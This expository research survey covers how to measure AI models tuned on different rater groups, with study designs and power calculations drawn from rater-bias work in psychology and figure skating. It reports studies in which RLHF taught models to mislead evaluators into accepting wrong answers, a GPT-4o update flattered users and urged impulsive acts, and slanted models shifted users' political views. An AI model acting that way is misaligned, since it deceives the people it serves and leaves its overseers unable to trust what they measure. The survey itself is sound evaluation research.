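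Scripted scenarios are useful for testing behaviour that has no answer key. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour. One is sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In one example, a user defends a flawed business plan by mentioning experience in a startup accelerator. The model passes if it maintains its criticism and fails if it gives way to the claimed authority without new evidence.

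Claude Opus 4.5 read the transcripts and scored them from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 90 percent of the scenarios and Mistral Large 3 passed 43 percent. Average scores for sycophancy ranged from 2.81 to 4.95, so the method can detect differences between models in a trait that raters may well encourage. The scores partly reflect how capable a model is (the correlation was 0.72 across 19 models), but that matters less when researchers compare two copies of the same model.

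This is much closer to using a language model as a common judge than to using an answer key. The scenario forces the model to act, and Claude decides whether the model met the written criteria for that case. People who rated a sample of the transcripts usually came within a point of Claude's score, though they often gave different reasons for failing a model.

### Approval without better results

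There is evidence from several quite different settings that how much people like a model's output can differ from how well the model does the task. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured both of these before and after training a model on general human preferences. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide whether the model had chosen the right answer to a question about a long passage, and paid them more when they decided correctly. Other people, with no time limit, had already determined the right answers.

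After the training, readers approved of the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but its accuracy had barely changed. A developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that the training had worked. Readers accepted 70 percent of the model's wrong answers, up from 47 percent. In a separate test with programming problems, students had ten minutes to check each program. Their approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, and they accepted 48 percent of the faulty programs, up from 30 percent.

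The models were small and are now old, and readers with more time might have caught more mistakes. But Wen and colleagues also rewarded other models for correct answers in training. Those models became more accurate, and people accepted their wrong answers far less often. So the problem came from what the training rewarded, which supports the argument for a measure outside the training target.

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and developers compare it with the old one. These users seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users and completed the release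 on April 25. It started withdrawing the update three days later because the model was flattering people, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

The episode counts against relying on approval, but it also exposed a weakness in behavioral tests. OpenAI's automated tests of behavior had also looked good, because none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Experts relying on their own taste were the ones who sensed a problem. A behavioral test detects only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to look for, while a person who talks to a model for an hour may notice others.

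### What flattering advice does to people

The users in OpenAI's test could say whether they liked the model, but not whether it gave them good advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans on the effects of flattering advice. In one, 800 participants each discussed a dispute from their own lives with a model over eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the model to endorse the participant's actions and another to disapprove of them.

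Participants who had the flattering version rated its answers about 9 percent higher and said they were more likely to return to it. Afterwards, they were also more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologize or make amends, by half a point.

Those are still statements about what people would do. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had agreed that the participant was in the wrong. They received either disapproving or flattering advice, then wrote a letter to the other person. Cheng and colleagues report that participants apologized or admitted fault in 75 percent of letters after the disapproving advice, but in only 50 percent after the flattering advice. Writing a letter is closer to real behavior than ticking a box, although participants didn't have to send it.

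The experiments had no neutral version of the model, so disapproving advice could have caused part of the gap by making people more contrite. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault, so a participant who became less willing to apologize may have had nothing to apologize for.

One of the experiments varied warmth separately from endorsement. Whether the answer endorsed people's actions had a significant effect on how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm, humanlike style did not. Group B rewarded the B-model for sympathy, but if that finding applies to career advice, the model can tell the woman that she sounds worn out without doing any harm. It would do harm if group B's ratings had also trained it to say that quitting is a wonderful idea, and it might be impossible to tell the two apart from group B's own scores.

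### Misjudging one's own speed

People can also be wrong about whether a tool helps them with ordinary work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran with 16 experienced software developers in early 2025. The developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they thought the reduction had been 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

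The measured times relied partly on self-report, because the developers logged their own time on each task. METR also had screen recordings, and the researchers labeled 143 hours of them in detail. The comparison is therefore between time added up task by task and the developers' overall impression at the end, when they were wrong about the direction of the effect.

The slowdown result is out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) reported on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial were an estimated 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits 4 percent faster, though both estimates had wide margins of error that included no effect. METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks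 they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

It is harder to say whether people still misjudge the benefit, and by how much. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much the value of their work had increased were 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven respondents put the increase in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

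Comparing two models avoids the worst of the recruitment problem, because every participant uses AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This figure does not depend on anyone's opinion of the models. Researchers could use the same design with the A-model and the B-model, although two copies of one model would presumably differ much less than two generations of Claude.

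### Changes of opinion

When liberals and conservatives train separate models, it is probably more interesting to measure whether each model moves its users toward its trainers' politics than to measure speed.

Experiments with slanted models suggest that a model can influence its users' opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. The assistant influenced the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and shifted the views the writers gave in a survey afterward.

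*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) looks at decisions as well as opinions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants made an allocation decision, submitted it to the model for feedback and then made a final decision. The change between the two decisions is a useful outcome because it shows what a person did with the advice, without anyone having to judge the model.

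The researchers created the slants by adding instructions to each message and checked them with a political questionnaire. The neutral version declined to take a stance on 76 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent for the conservative version and none for the liberal one. It therefore differed from the others in willingness to answer as well as politics, and a comparison with it could confuse the effects of the two. Models tuned by different groups could have the same problem if one group's feedback taught its model to avoid politics.

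A third experiment, in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), used existing models. For each topic, the researchers picked the most liberal and most conservative model they had measured. Respondents knew only whether they had a chat box, not which model was behind it or which way it leaned. The study reports that the models influenced political attitudes.

None of these results can be attributed to raters. In two of the experiments, researchers had told the models to take a side or set them up to do so, which probably produces a stronger slant than training on ratings would. The third used commercial models that differ in many ways besides their raters. A group's feedback could still change a model's answers without changing anyone's mind. Törnberg and colleagues' simulated audiences did change their models' answers, so there is at least a change whose effect on people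 can be tested.

A clear shift in opinion would show that the raters' influence reaches people who never agreed to it, which is worth knowing whichever model one prefers. It wouldn't show which model was better, because liberals and conservatives may disagree about whether it is good that the liberals' model moves people to the left.

### Who decides what counts

Critics can fairly say that this approach only moves the value judgment to an earlier stage. Someone still has to decide whether apologizing is better than standing one's ground, or whether a quick answer is worth a few more mistakes, and that decision may determine which model wins. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their scenarios are in English and mostly reflect Western norms. A group that values deference to experience might not consider it a failure when a model yields to someone who has founded a company.

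The objection is correct, but it applies to every way of judging a model. Behavioral measures deal with it better because researchers can choose the outcome before training and ask both groups to agree to it. An evaluator who gives the A-model an 8 also relies on some standard, but nobody else can see it or dispute it in advance.

Measuring behaviour and task results helps more when the groups agree on what a good outcome is. Liberals and conservatives would easily agree that a model should help people add up their expenses correctly, but they might disagree about when a person ought to apologize. They would not agree on which way opinions about abortion should move, so researchers can report how far those opinions shifted but can't score the shift as good or bad.

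It is also hard to think of a task that would measure a difference in tone. Group B wanted two paragraphs of sympathy, and a member who gets them after a bad week has received something of value even if she makes the same decision about her job. A study that counted only decisions would not measure that benefit. For differences like this, the group's own preferences are the best evidence available.

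Recording what people do, such as how often they return to the B-model, doesn't necessarily avoid this problem, because return visits are mostly another way of expressing approval. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more inclined to return to the model that flattered them, and OpenAI's A/B tests look at usage patterns alongside users' ratings.

### A study that measures both

Researchers could collect ratings and results from the same people and see where the two differ. For example, they could tune five copies of a model on liberals' ratings of a set of answers and five on conservatives' ratings of the same answers. Using several copies per group would allow for chance differences between training runs. They could then recruit new liberals and conservatives and randomly assign each person one of the ten copies or the original model, all under the same neutral name.

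Each person gets ten problems with known answers. For example, they might have to work out which of four insurance plans would cost a family least over the year, given the family's expected medical bills. People answer alone first, then again with the model's help. Next they discuss a policy question with the model, such as whether the government should cap rents. They state their opinion on a seven-point scale before the conversation, right after it and a month later. They rate the model at the end of the first session, so that thinking about whether they like it doesn't affect the rest of that session.

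The effect of a group's feedback on opinions is then a subtraction:

effect of the feedback = average change among users of that group's copies − average change among users of the original model

Suppose that support for rent caps rises by 0.5 points among people who used the liberals' copies, falls by 0.1 among those who used the conservatives' copies and rises by 0.2 among those who used the original (all invented figures). Subtracting the original's 0.2 from each gives an effect of +0.3 for the liberals' feedback and −0.3 for the conservatives'. The subtraction matters because people may change their minds just from thinking about rents for ten minutes, or because the original model already leaned one way.

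The insurance problems require a fairly large sample. If people's scores typically vary by about 20 percentage points around the average, the number of users needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point gap, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is roughly:

users per trainer group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 / 5)² ≈ 250

This treats the five copies in each set as interchangeable, so the real number would be higher if they varied much. Some participants would also drop out during a month's delay. The researchers should report how many people drop out with each model, since METR's experience suggests that people given a tool they don't want may not finish the work.

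If conservatives rated the conservatives' copies higher but solved the insurance problems equally well with either set, the feedback would have made the model more agreeable to them without making it more useful on that task. If they rated those copies higher but solved fewer problems with them, their approval would be misleading in much the way Wen and colleagues found. Opinions on rents could change in either case.

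The rater-influence studies by Ali and colleagues and by Törnberg and colleagues judged the finished models only by their answers. Huang and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring task results by testing knowledge and mathematics, but they didn't test whether either model helped anyone solve a problem or changed anyone's mind. Another team may have run a study that measured these outcomes.

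## What crossing trainer groups with evaluator groups can show

In that proposed study, a crossed design, liberals and conservatives would both rate the copies trained by each side. Crossing helps separate a model's quality from its evaluators' generosity and particular tastes, which a matched evaluation mixes together.

### Four scores and what they contain

A simple model of the ratings treats each score as a sum:

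score = overall mean + trainer effect + evaluator leniency + interaction

The overall mean is the average of all the scores. The trainer effect is how far one group's model scores above or below that mean, averaged across all evaluator groups. Evaluator leniency is how far one group's scores are above or below the mean, averaged across all models. The interaction is the remaining variation, which depends on the particular pairing of trainers and evaluators. If models score especially well with the people who trained them, that advantage is part of the interaction.

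Suppose the two groups give these scores (the figures are invented).

| | Group A's score | Group B's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-model | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| B-model | 60 | 66 | 63 |
| Average | 65 | 58 | 61.5 |

In a matched evaluation, researchers see only the 70 and the 66, so the A-model is ahead by 4. Across both groups, however, the B-model is ahead by 3. Group A is also more lenient than group B by 7 points. Each group prefers its own model, group A by 10 points and group B by 16, so the own-group advantage is:

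(10 + 16) / 2 = 13

Splitting the two matched scores into their parts shows where the lead of 4 came from.

| | Overall mean | Trainer effect | Leniency | Interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-model, judged by A | 61.5 | −1.5 | +3.5 | +6.5 | 70 |
| B-model, judged by B | 61.5 | +1.5 | −3.5 | +6.5 | 66 |
| Difference | 0 | −3 | +7 | 0 | 4 |

The A-model's lead is group A's extra leniency (7) minus the A-model's true deficit (3). The interaction adds 6.5 to both scores, so it cancels out.

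For the same reason, matched data can't show the 13-point own-group advantage, however many people take part. Suppose group B had given the A-model 63 instead of 50, and group A had given the B-model 73 instead of 60. The matched scores would still be 70 and 66, the B-model would still be 3 points better, and group A would still be 7 points more lenient. But both groups would prefer the B-model by 3 points, so the own-group advantage would be zero.

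Even with all four scores, the B-model leads by 3 only if the two groups are weighted equally. If three-quarters of users belong to group A, the A-model leads with a weighted average of 65 to the B-model's 61.5.

Group B prefers its own model by 16 points and group A by only 10, but this doesn't show that group B is more partial. The B-model's 3-point lead explains the difference, since it takes 3 points off group A's preference for its own model and adds 3 to group B's. The scores are also consistent with group A being impartial, in which case the A-model would be 10 points better and group B's verdict would be off by 26. If group B were the impartial one, the B-model would be 16 points better, and the error of 26 would be in group A's verdict.

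A crossed design measures how much the groups disagree. To decide which group is wrong, researchers need a standard other than the groups' own ratings. If each model simply suits the people who trained it, perhaps neither group is wrong.

### Language models in both roles

No known study has had two groups of people each train a model and then judge both models, though one may exist. Kirk and colleagues' simulated panels only chose among finished models. Bansal and Maini's small simulation used language models as both trainers and evaluators. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) did the same on a larger scale.

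The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained a copy of each of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers, which produced six "students". The smaller models had no earlier training in following instructions, so they had not already picked up another model's style in that way. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the students in head-to-head comparisons on two standard sets of questions, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805).

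Head-to-head comparison removes leniency, because a judge can't prefer both answers. To measure what was left, Li and colleagues defined a preference leakage score for each pair of judges. For each student, they took the win rate from its own teacher and compared it with the average of the win rates from the two judges:

student's excess = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

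The preference leakage score is the mean of the two students' excesses. Suppose each judge prefers its own student 60 percent of the time. Each student then wins 60 percent of comparisons judged by its teacher and 40 percent of those judged by the other judge, for an average of 50 percent. Each student's excess is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20 percent, so the score is also 20 percent.

In one of the real comparisons, GPT-4o preferred its own Mistral student to Gemini's 55.1 percent of the time, and Gemini preferred its own 63.2 percent of the time, so each judge would have declared its own student the winner. The preference leakage score was 18.4 percent. GPT-4o preferred its own student by 10.2 points and Gemini by 26.4, so the own-group advantage, calculated as it was for groups A and B, was 18.3 points. The two measures are nearly equal whenever the students are about equally good and there are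 no ties.

The table gives the scores for each pair, averaged over the two sets of questions.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The two student models gave the same ordering, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one of them. The near-zero scores in the last row show that judges don't automatically favor their own students. GPT-4o and Llama may give high scores to the same kind of answer, in which case a student of either would score well with both. A crossed design can only detect standards that differ between its groups. If groups A and B both rewarded confident but wrong answers, the own-group advantage would be zero and both models would score well.

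Li and colleagues also tried to find out which judges were most biased by having three people compare answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the majority view, Gemini favored its own students most, followed by GPT-4o, and Llama did so least. The human comparisons provide an outside standard that the four scores lack, but with only three people, the ranking may partly reflect which judges happened to share their taste.

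### Related judges, preference tuning and subjective questions

A judge can favor a student it did not teach. Li and colleagues tested this with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The score for these students was 23.6 percent when their teachers judged them. The researchers then trained new students on answers written by the original ones and had GPT-4o and Gemini judge the new students. The score was still about 20 percent. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, other models from the same series as the teachers, judged the original students, the score was 8.9 percent. With judges from older series, it was 2.8 percent.

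These related judges resemble held-out raters from group A. Replacing the trainers with such raters would probably reduce the own-group advantage without eliminating it.

The students in the main experiment learned by copying their teachers' answers rather than through preference tuning. In a version closer to a rater-influence study, Li and colleagues first trained the students on answers that people had written. GPT-4o and Gemini then only chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers tuned the students on those choices with DPO. The score dropped to 5.2 percent. Judges seem to pass on their preferences much less by choosing between answers than by writing them. Human raters usually just choose, so the own-group advantage in a rater-influence study may be small. But this experiment tested only one pair of judges, and groups of people might disagree more than GPT-4o and Gemini do.

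The bias was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and programming, which the researchers class as subjective because a task can have more than one good solution. (One sentence in the paper says that the problem is worse for objective questions, but this contradicts the results.) The bias was also stronger when judges gave fairness as the reason for their verdict than when they gave completeness. A crossed study that tested the A-model and the B-model only on arithmetic might therefore find no own-group advantage, even if group B strongly preferred its own model's career advice.

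Much of the bias came from the style and formatting of the answers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Removing the formatting had almost the same effect. The researchers could run a similar test on the A-model by rewriting its advice to match the length and tone of the B-model's. If group A still preferred the A-model's advice, the preference would more likely be about its content.

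### Supervisors and workers of the same race

Personnel psychologists faced the same problem long before language models, when they asked whether supervisors favor workers of their own race. A worker's rating depends on the worker's performance, the supervisor's generosity, and any favoritism. The worker corresponds to the model and the supervisor to the evaluator, although supervisors' ratings did not train the worker.

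Kraiger and Ford's *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings* (1985) covered 74 studies with white raters (17,159 workers) and 14 with black raters (2,428 workers). Raters of both races tended to rate workers of their own race higher. The correlation between workers' race and their ratings was 0.183 among white raters and −0.220 among black raters. McKay and McDaniel's *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance* (2006) restates these correlations as gaps of 0.37 and 0.45 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely ratings typically vary. The average of the two gaps is an own-group advantage of 0.41 standard deviations.

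This figure has a serious weakness because the white and black raters did not assess the same workers. The black workers rated by black supervisors may have been better at their jobs than those rated by white supervisors. The same problem would arise if group A and group B judged different copies of the B-model.

Sackett and DuBois (1991) addressed this by using workers rated by both a white and a black rater. Mracek (2011) quotes their figures in a master's thesis, *Locus of Rater-Ratee Race Effects as Influenced by Rating Source*. Black raters rated black workers 0.02 to 0.10 standard deviations higher than white raters did, while the two groups' ratings of white workers differed by no more than 0.003. The own-group advantage is therefore about 0.01 to 0.05, far below the earlier 0.41. Both groups of raters also rated white workers higher on average, so the earlier finding that black raters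 favored black workers over white ones disappeared. Some of the change may come from the different workplaces in the two reviews, but it shows how misleading an incomplete crossing can be.

A complete crossing can also reveal an effect that an incomplete one hides. In *Rater-Ratee Race Effects in Developmental Performance Ratings of Managers*, Mount and colleagues (1997) found that white peers favored white managers, but only in an analysis limited to managers with raters of both races. Their results also separate leniency from interaction. Black raters gave higher ratings than white raters to managers of both races, which is leniency, and the difference was larger for black managers, which is an interaction. The design made little difference in *Examination of Race and Sex Effects on Performance Ratings*, where Pulakos, White and colleagues (1989) found very small effects in ratings of 8,642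 soldiers whether or not each soldier had a rater of each race.

Psychologists still disagreed about what the small remaining interaction meant. Mracek describes Sackett and DuBois as reluctant to call it bias, since nobody knew the workers' true performance. White raters might have been marking black workers down, black raters might have been marking them up, or both. Stauffer and Buckley (2005) replied in *The existence and nature of racial bias in supervisory ratings* that the same data showed that racial bias may exist and matters in practice. Without knowing the workers' true performance, we can't tell which group of raters is wrong. But if both groups are trying to measure the same thing and systematically disagree about the same workers, at least one of them is getting something wrong. Even a small distortion can do real harm if it affects many promotions.

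To find out which group was at fault, Mracek compared ratings with tests of workers' technical knowledge and proficiency. Both supervisors and fellow workers had rated minority workers higher than the tests implied, and majority workers accurately. Supervisors from the racial majority had not marked minority workers down. This conclusion depends on the tests, which would miss qualities such as a worker's patience with customers. *Three approaches to the investigation of subgroup bias* used Army data to check whether measured performance could explain the interaction. The interaction remained after the researchers removed the part of the ratings that other performance measures accounted for.

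### Judges and skaters from the same country

Sports provide better data on own-group advantage because several judges from different countries score the same performance. *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2012) reports that figure skating judges ranked skaters from their own country 0.45 standard deviations higher than other judges did. The standard deviation is the typical spread among judges of the same performance, so differences in skating ability don't affect it.

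Zitzewitz says that 20 to 25 performances are enough to detect the effect because it is so large. Averaging over n performances divides the chance variation by √n, and a result reaches the usual 5 percent significance level when it is about 1.96 times that variation. With 20 performances, the ratio is 0.45 × √20, or about 2.0.

After vote-trading scandals at the Olympics in 1998 and 2002, the International Skating Union stopped disclosing which judge gave which mark. Zitzewitz could then no longer compare a skater's compatriot with the other judges. Instead, he compared the same skaters' scores with and without a compatriot on the panel, using a model much like the one for groups A and B:

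score = skater's usual quality + leniency of the round + effect of having a compatriot judge + chance

Skaters might perform better when a compatriot is judging. To rule this out, he checked the parts of the score that involve little judgment, which are the points a formula gives for difficulty and the deductions for obvious faults such as falls. Having a compatriot on the panel didn't affect these, but it raised the subjective marks. Li and colleagues' models likewise showed less bias on questions with definite answers.

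Comparing evaluators can understate a bias if they influence each other. In the skating data, when a skater had a compatriot on the panel, the other judges gave higher marks too. Zitzewitz attributes 70 to 75 percent of the total effect on average scores to those other judges and suspects vote trading. Comparing the compatriot's marks with the rest of the panel's would therefore understate the skater's benefit. The same could happen if members of groups A and B discussed the models before scoring them, because group B's scores would reflect some of group A's preference. In *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski found that ski jumping judges also favored their compatriots but that other judges' scores didn't change, so this influence isn't inevitable.

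The bias in skating has outlasted reforms meant to limit judges' discretion. Lev Akabas of the sports business outlet Sportico found that 30 of 36 judges in the short programs at the 2026 Winter Olympics scored their own country's skaters more favorably. On average, a judge from the skater's country gave 1.93 points more in the short program and 3.34 more in the long program.

### One model per group

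These studies include many workers of each race and many skaters from each country, but a rater-influence study with a single A-model and a single B-model is like a study of national bias with one skater from each country. If the B-model comes out 3 points ahead, group B's feedback may be better, or that training run may have gone well by chance. The own-group advantage has the same problem. If group A likes terse answers, an A-model that happened to turn out especially terse would appeal to group A for reasons that have little to do with the group's feedback.

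A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In the example, the A-model scored 20 points higher with group A than with group B, and the B-model scored 6 points lower. Half the difference between +20 and −6 is 13, the same own-group advantage as before. Suppose that chance in training typically moves each of these gaps by 8 points from one run to the next. The uncertainty from training alone is then:

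margin of error = 1.96 × 8 / √(2 × number of copies per group)

With one copy per group, the margin is about 11 points either way, almost as large as the advantage. Hiring ten thousand evaluators would not reduce it, because they would all be judging the same two models. Researchers also couldn't estimate the 8-point variation between copies if each group had only one. With five copies per group, the margin is about 5 points.

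Retraining on exactly the same feedback shows how much the training process varies, but not whether another 100 members of group A would have produced a similar model. To test that, researchers should train each copy on feedback from different members of the group. Ali and colleagues and Törnberg and colleagues each trained several models per group, which is better than training only one per group.

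### Evaluators, questions and differences within a group

The evaluators are also a sample, and so are the questions. If 100 people each compare the two models on 20 questions, the researchers have 2,000 comparisons but not 2,000 independent pieces of evidence, because someone who dislikes sympathy will dislike it on most of the questions. Even if the correlation among one person's comparisons is only 0.1, they are worth roughly:

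2,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 690 independent comparisons

The choice of questions causes a similar problem. Group B's preference for its own model might come from three questions about bereavement. Researchers can account for chance in which people and questions were chosen by using a statistical model that treats both as random draws, or by repeatedly resampling both and recalculating the advantage.

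Li and colleagues resampled only the questions, drawing 10,000 random versions of Arena-Hard. They found that the bias in the pairs that included Gemini was too large to be explained by the chance selection of questions. This is good evidence about those particular students, but not about students they might train again. They repeated their experiments three times with similar results, but don't say whether they retrained the students each time. The judges' instructions also mattered. Rewriting them raised the score for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7 to 38.7 percent on Arena-Hard, and lowered it from 18.4 to 16.5 percent on AlpacaEval.

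People in the same group also differ in their preferences. If group A prefers the A-model by an average of 10 points, nearly everyone may mildly prefer it, or a third of the group may strongly prefer it while the rest have no preference. Researchers should therefore report the spread of individual preferences as well as the average. In Ali and colleagues' study, members of the same political or ethnic group often disagreed about toxicity, so it is risky to assume that a group shares one preference.

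Groups may also differ in ways other than the one they are labeled by. If the conservatives in a study are mostly older than the liberals, an advantage that seems to come from politics could come from age. Petrova and colleagues found that age divided people's preferences more than politics did. Recruiting groups with similar ages, or comparing people of the same age across groups, would help separate the two effects.

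A placebo test would be a further check. Zitzewitz looked at whether skaters scored higher when a judge's first name or surname began with the same letter as theirs, and it made no difference once he accounted for nationality. Researchers could similarly divide all their raters into two groups at random, train models on each group and have both groups judge both sets of models. If the trainers and evaluators are different people, the average own-group advantage over several such splits should be close to zero. If it isn't, something other than group membership is producing it.

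### How many evaluators

The number of evaluators depends mainly on how large the own-group advantage is likely to be. Suppose each evaluator scores both models, and people's preferences between the two typically vary by about 20 points around their group's average. To match the 80 percent chance of detection in the insurance example, researchers need about:

evaluators per group = ½ × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 / advantage)²

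| Own-group advantage | Evaluators per group |
|---|---|
| 13 points | 10 |
| 5 points | 63 |
| 2 points | 392 |
| 1 point | 1,568 |

Ten people per group would be enough for the invented example, but real advantages may be much smaller. If individual ratings also have a standard deviation of about 20 points, the largest advantage implied by Sackett and DuBois's figures, 0.05 standard deviations, is one point on this scale. These group sizes are minimums because they account only for chance differences in who the evaluators are. A study with too few copies of each model would be unreliable even with enough evaluators.

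Comparing two own-group advantages, such as those of older and younger evaluators, is much harder than detecting an overall advantage. Each age group contains half the people, and chance affects both estimates, so detecting a difference of a given size takes four times as many people as detecting an overall advantage of that size. If the difference is half the size of the overall advantage, it takes 16 times as many. For an overall advantage of 5 points, that is about 1,000 evaluators per group instead of 63.

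Unequal group sizes also make the comparison less precise for the same total number of evaluators. *Differential Prediction (2008)*, a Virginia Tech thesis, used simulations to study how easily researchers could detect an interaction between a rater's race and a worker's race. The three factors that mattered most were the balance between the two groups of raters, the total sample size and the size of the bias. A panel of 180 people from group A and 20 from group B estimates the own-group advantage about as precisely as 36 from each. Researchers who recruit from the general population will often face this problem when one group is a small minority, and adding more people from the majority will barely help.

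## Whether preference for one's own group's model is success or bias

Suppose a study with enough evaluators finds that groups A and B each prefer the model they trained, by an average of 13 points. Researchers will probably call this alignment if the evaluators are people, because the tuning has given each group what it wanted, but they call the same result contamination if the evaluators are language models. OpenAI counted it as a success that InstructGPT's contractors preferred the model trained on their rankings, while Li and colleagues treated Gemini's preference for its own student as a fault in the evaluation.

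The scores alone can't justify treating the two cases differently. That also requires knowing why each group prefers its own model and whether the group was entitled to decide what a good answer is.

### Four reasons to prefer one's own model

Group A might prefer the A-model because it serves values the group's members would still hold after thinking them over. For example, they may believe that someone about to quit her job needs a clear instruction, and that sympathy would only distract her. They may instead be used to short, blunt sentences and find the same advice less convincing in the B-model's style. If they know which model is theirs, they may also favor it out of loyalty.

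Finally, group A and its model may share a mistake. Suppose most of group A wrongly believe that anyone who quits a job can collect unemployment benefits at once. They would have picked answers containing this claim, the A-model would have learned to repeat it, and they would now praise the model for being correct.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same group, but they lead to different predictions about what will happen to the group's preference when researchers change the evaluation conditions.

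| Reason for the preference | Hide the labels | Equalize the style | Check the answers | Allow time and counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered values | Stays | Mostly stays, unless the group values the style itself | Doesn't extend to answers the group knows are wrong | Stays |
| Familiar style | Stays | Shrinks | About as strong for wrong answers as for right ones | Shrinks if members decide that style doesn't matter |
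| Known label | Disappears | Stays while the labels are visible | About as strong for wrong answers as for right ones | May shrink as members attend to the content |
| Shared errors | Stays | Stays | Strongest on questions the group gets wrong | Shrinks if the arguments expose the error |

Hiding the labels rules out loyalty, but any preference that remains could still come from a shared mistake. The results of equalizing the style are harder to interpret. If researchers cut the sympathy from the B-model's answers and group B no longer prefers them, the group may have been responding to a superficial habit, or the researchers may have removed what it valued.

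Time and counterarguments could help to distinguish success from bias. For example, Group B could read the best case for brisk advice, wait a week and rate the answers again. This test can mislead, because a skilful argument can lead people to abandon a sound preference, and stubborn people may keep a mistaken one. It works best alongside answers that researchers can check.

### Whether the raters are authorities

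Even a complete explanation wouldn't settle whether the preference is a success. That also depends on what the raters were there to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles they can have:

- **Extension.** Raters apply the developers' own judgment to cases that the developers have no time to consider, and the developers can overrule them.
- **Evidence.** Raters help the developers find out something that doesn't depend on the raters' say-so, such as a medical fact or what a community finds offensive.
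- **Authority.** Raters decide the matter, rather like a small legislature, and the developers have reason to follow them even when they disagree.

A group's preference for the model it trained is a success if the group has authority over what counts as a good answer and its view is reasonable. If the group's ratings are instead evidence about what a good answer is, the same preference may be an error. Authority is the hardest role for raters to earn. Coyne argues that they have it only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, and that the developers probably also have to agree to be bound by their ratings.

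Three prompts show how much depends on the role. In the first, a user has had a bad week, and the assistant can answer warmly or briskly. There is no fact about which tone is right. Coyne gives the decision to the developers, who own the product and have an interest in how it talks, although raters may know more about what customers like. Group B therefore has no right to a sympathetic assistant. But if the developers aim to please group B, the test is whether the group likes the tone. Its preference for the B-model is then a success even if it comes from familiarity, which is a good reason to like a tone.

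In the second, a user asks whether the government should cap rents. Reasonable people persistently disagree about such questions, and Coyne thinks developers should seek binding input from the community at large. Liberals are only part of that community. If they prefer the liberals' model, that may count as success for an assistant that only liberals use, but for one that everybody uses, it means that one side's views prevailed.

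The third user asks whether she can collect benefits if she quits. Here the raters' judgments are evidence about the correct answer, and group A is mistaken to prefer a model that repeats its misconception, even if the group sincerely believes that misconception.

Some prompts raise two of these issues at once. One of Coyne's examples is whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Who won is a fact, but Coyne treats the choice between answering and declining as a matter for democratic input. One could object that a majority might then vote to have the assistant withhold a true answer. Even on Coyne's view, though, a group that prefers a model that declines would be different from one that prefers a model that names the wrong winner.

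Coyne recommends collecting a separate rating for each quality instead of one overall verdict, and evaluators could do the same. An own-group advantage of 13 points might be the average of 30 points on tone, 8 on policy and 1 on facts. That split would be fairly harmless in a model made for that group, but if the 30 points were on facts, the model would be repeating its trainers' mistakes.

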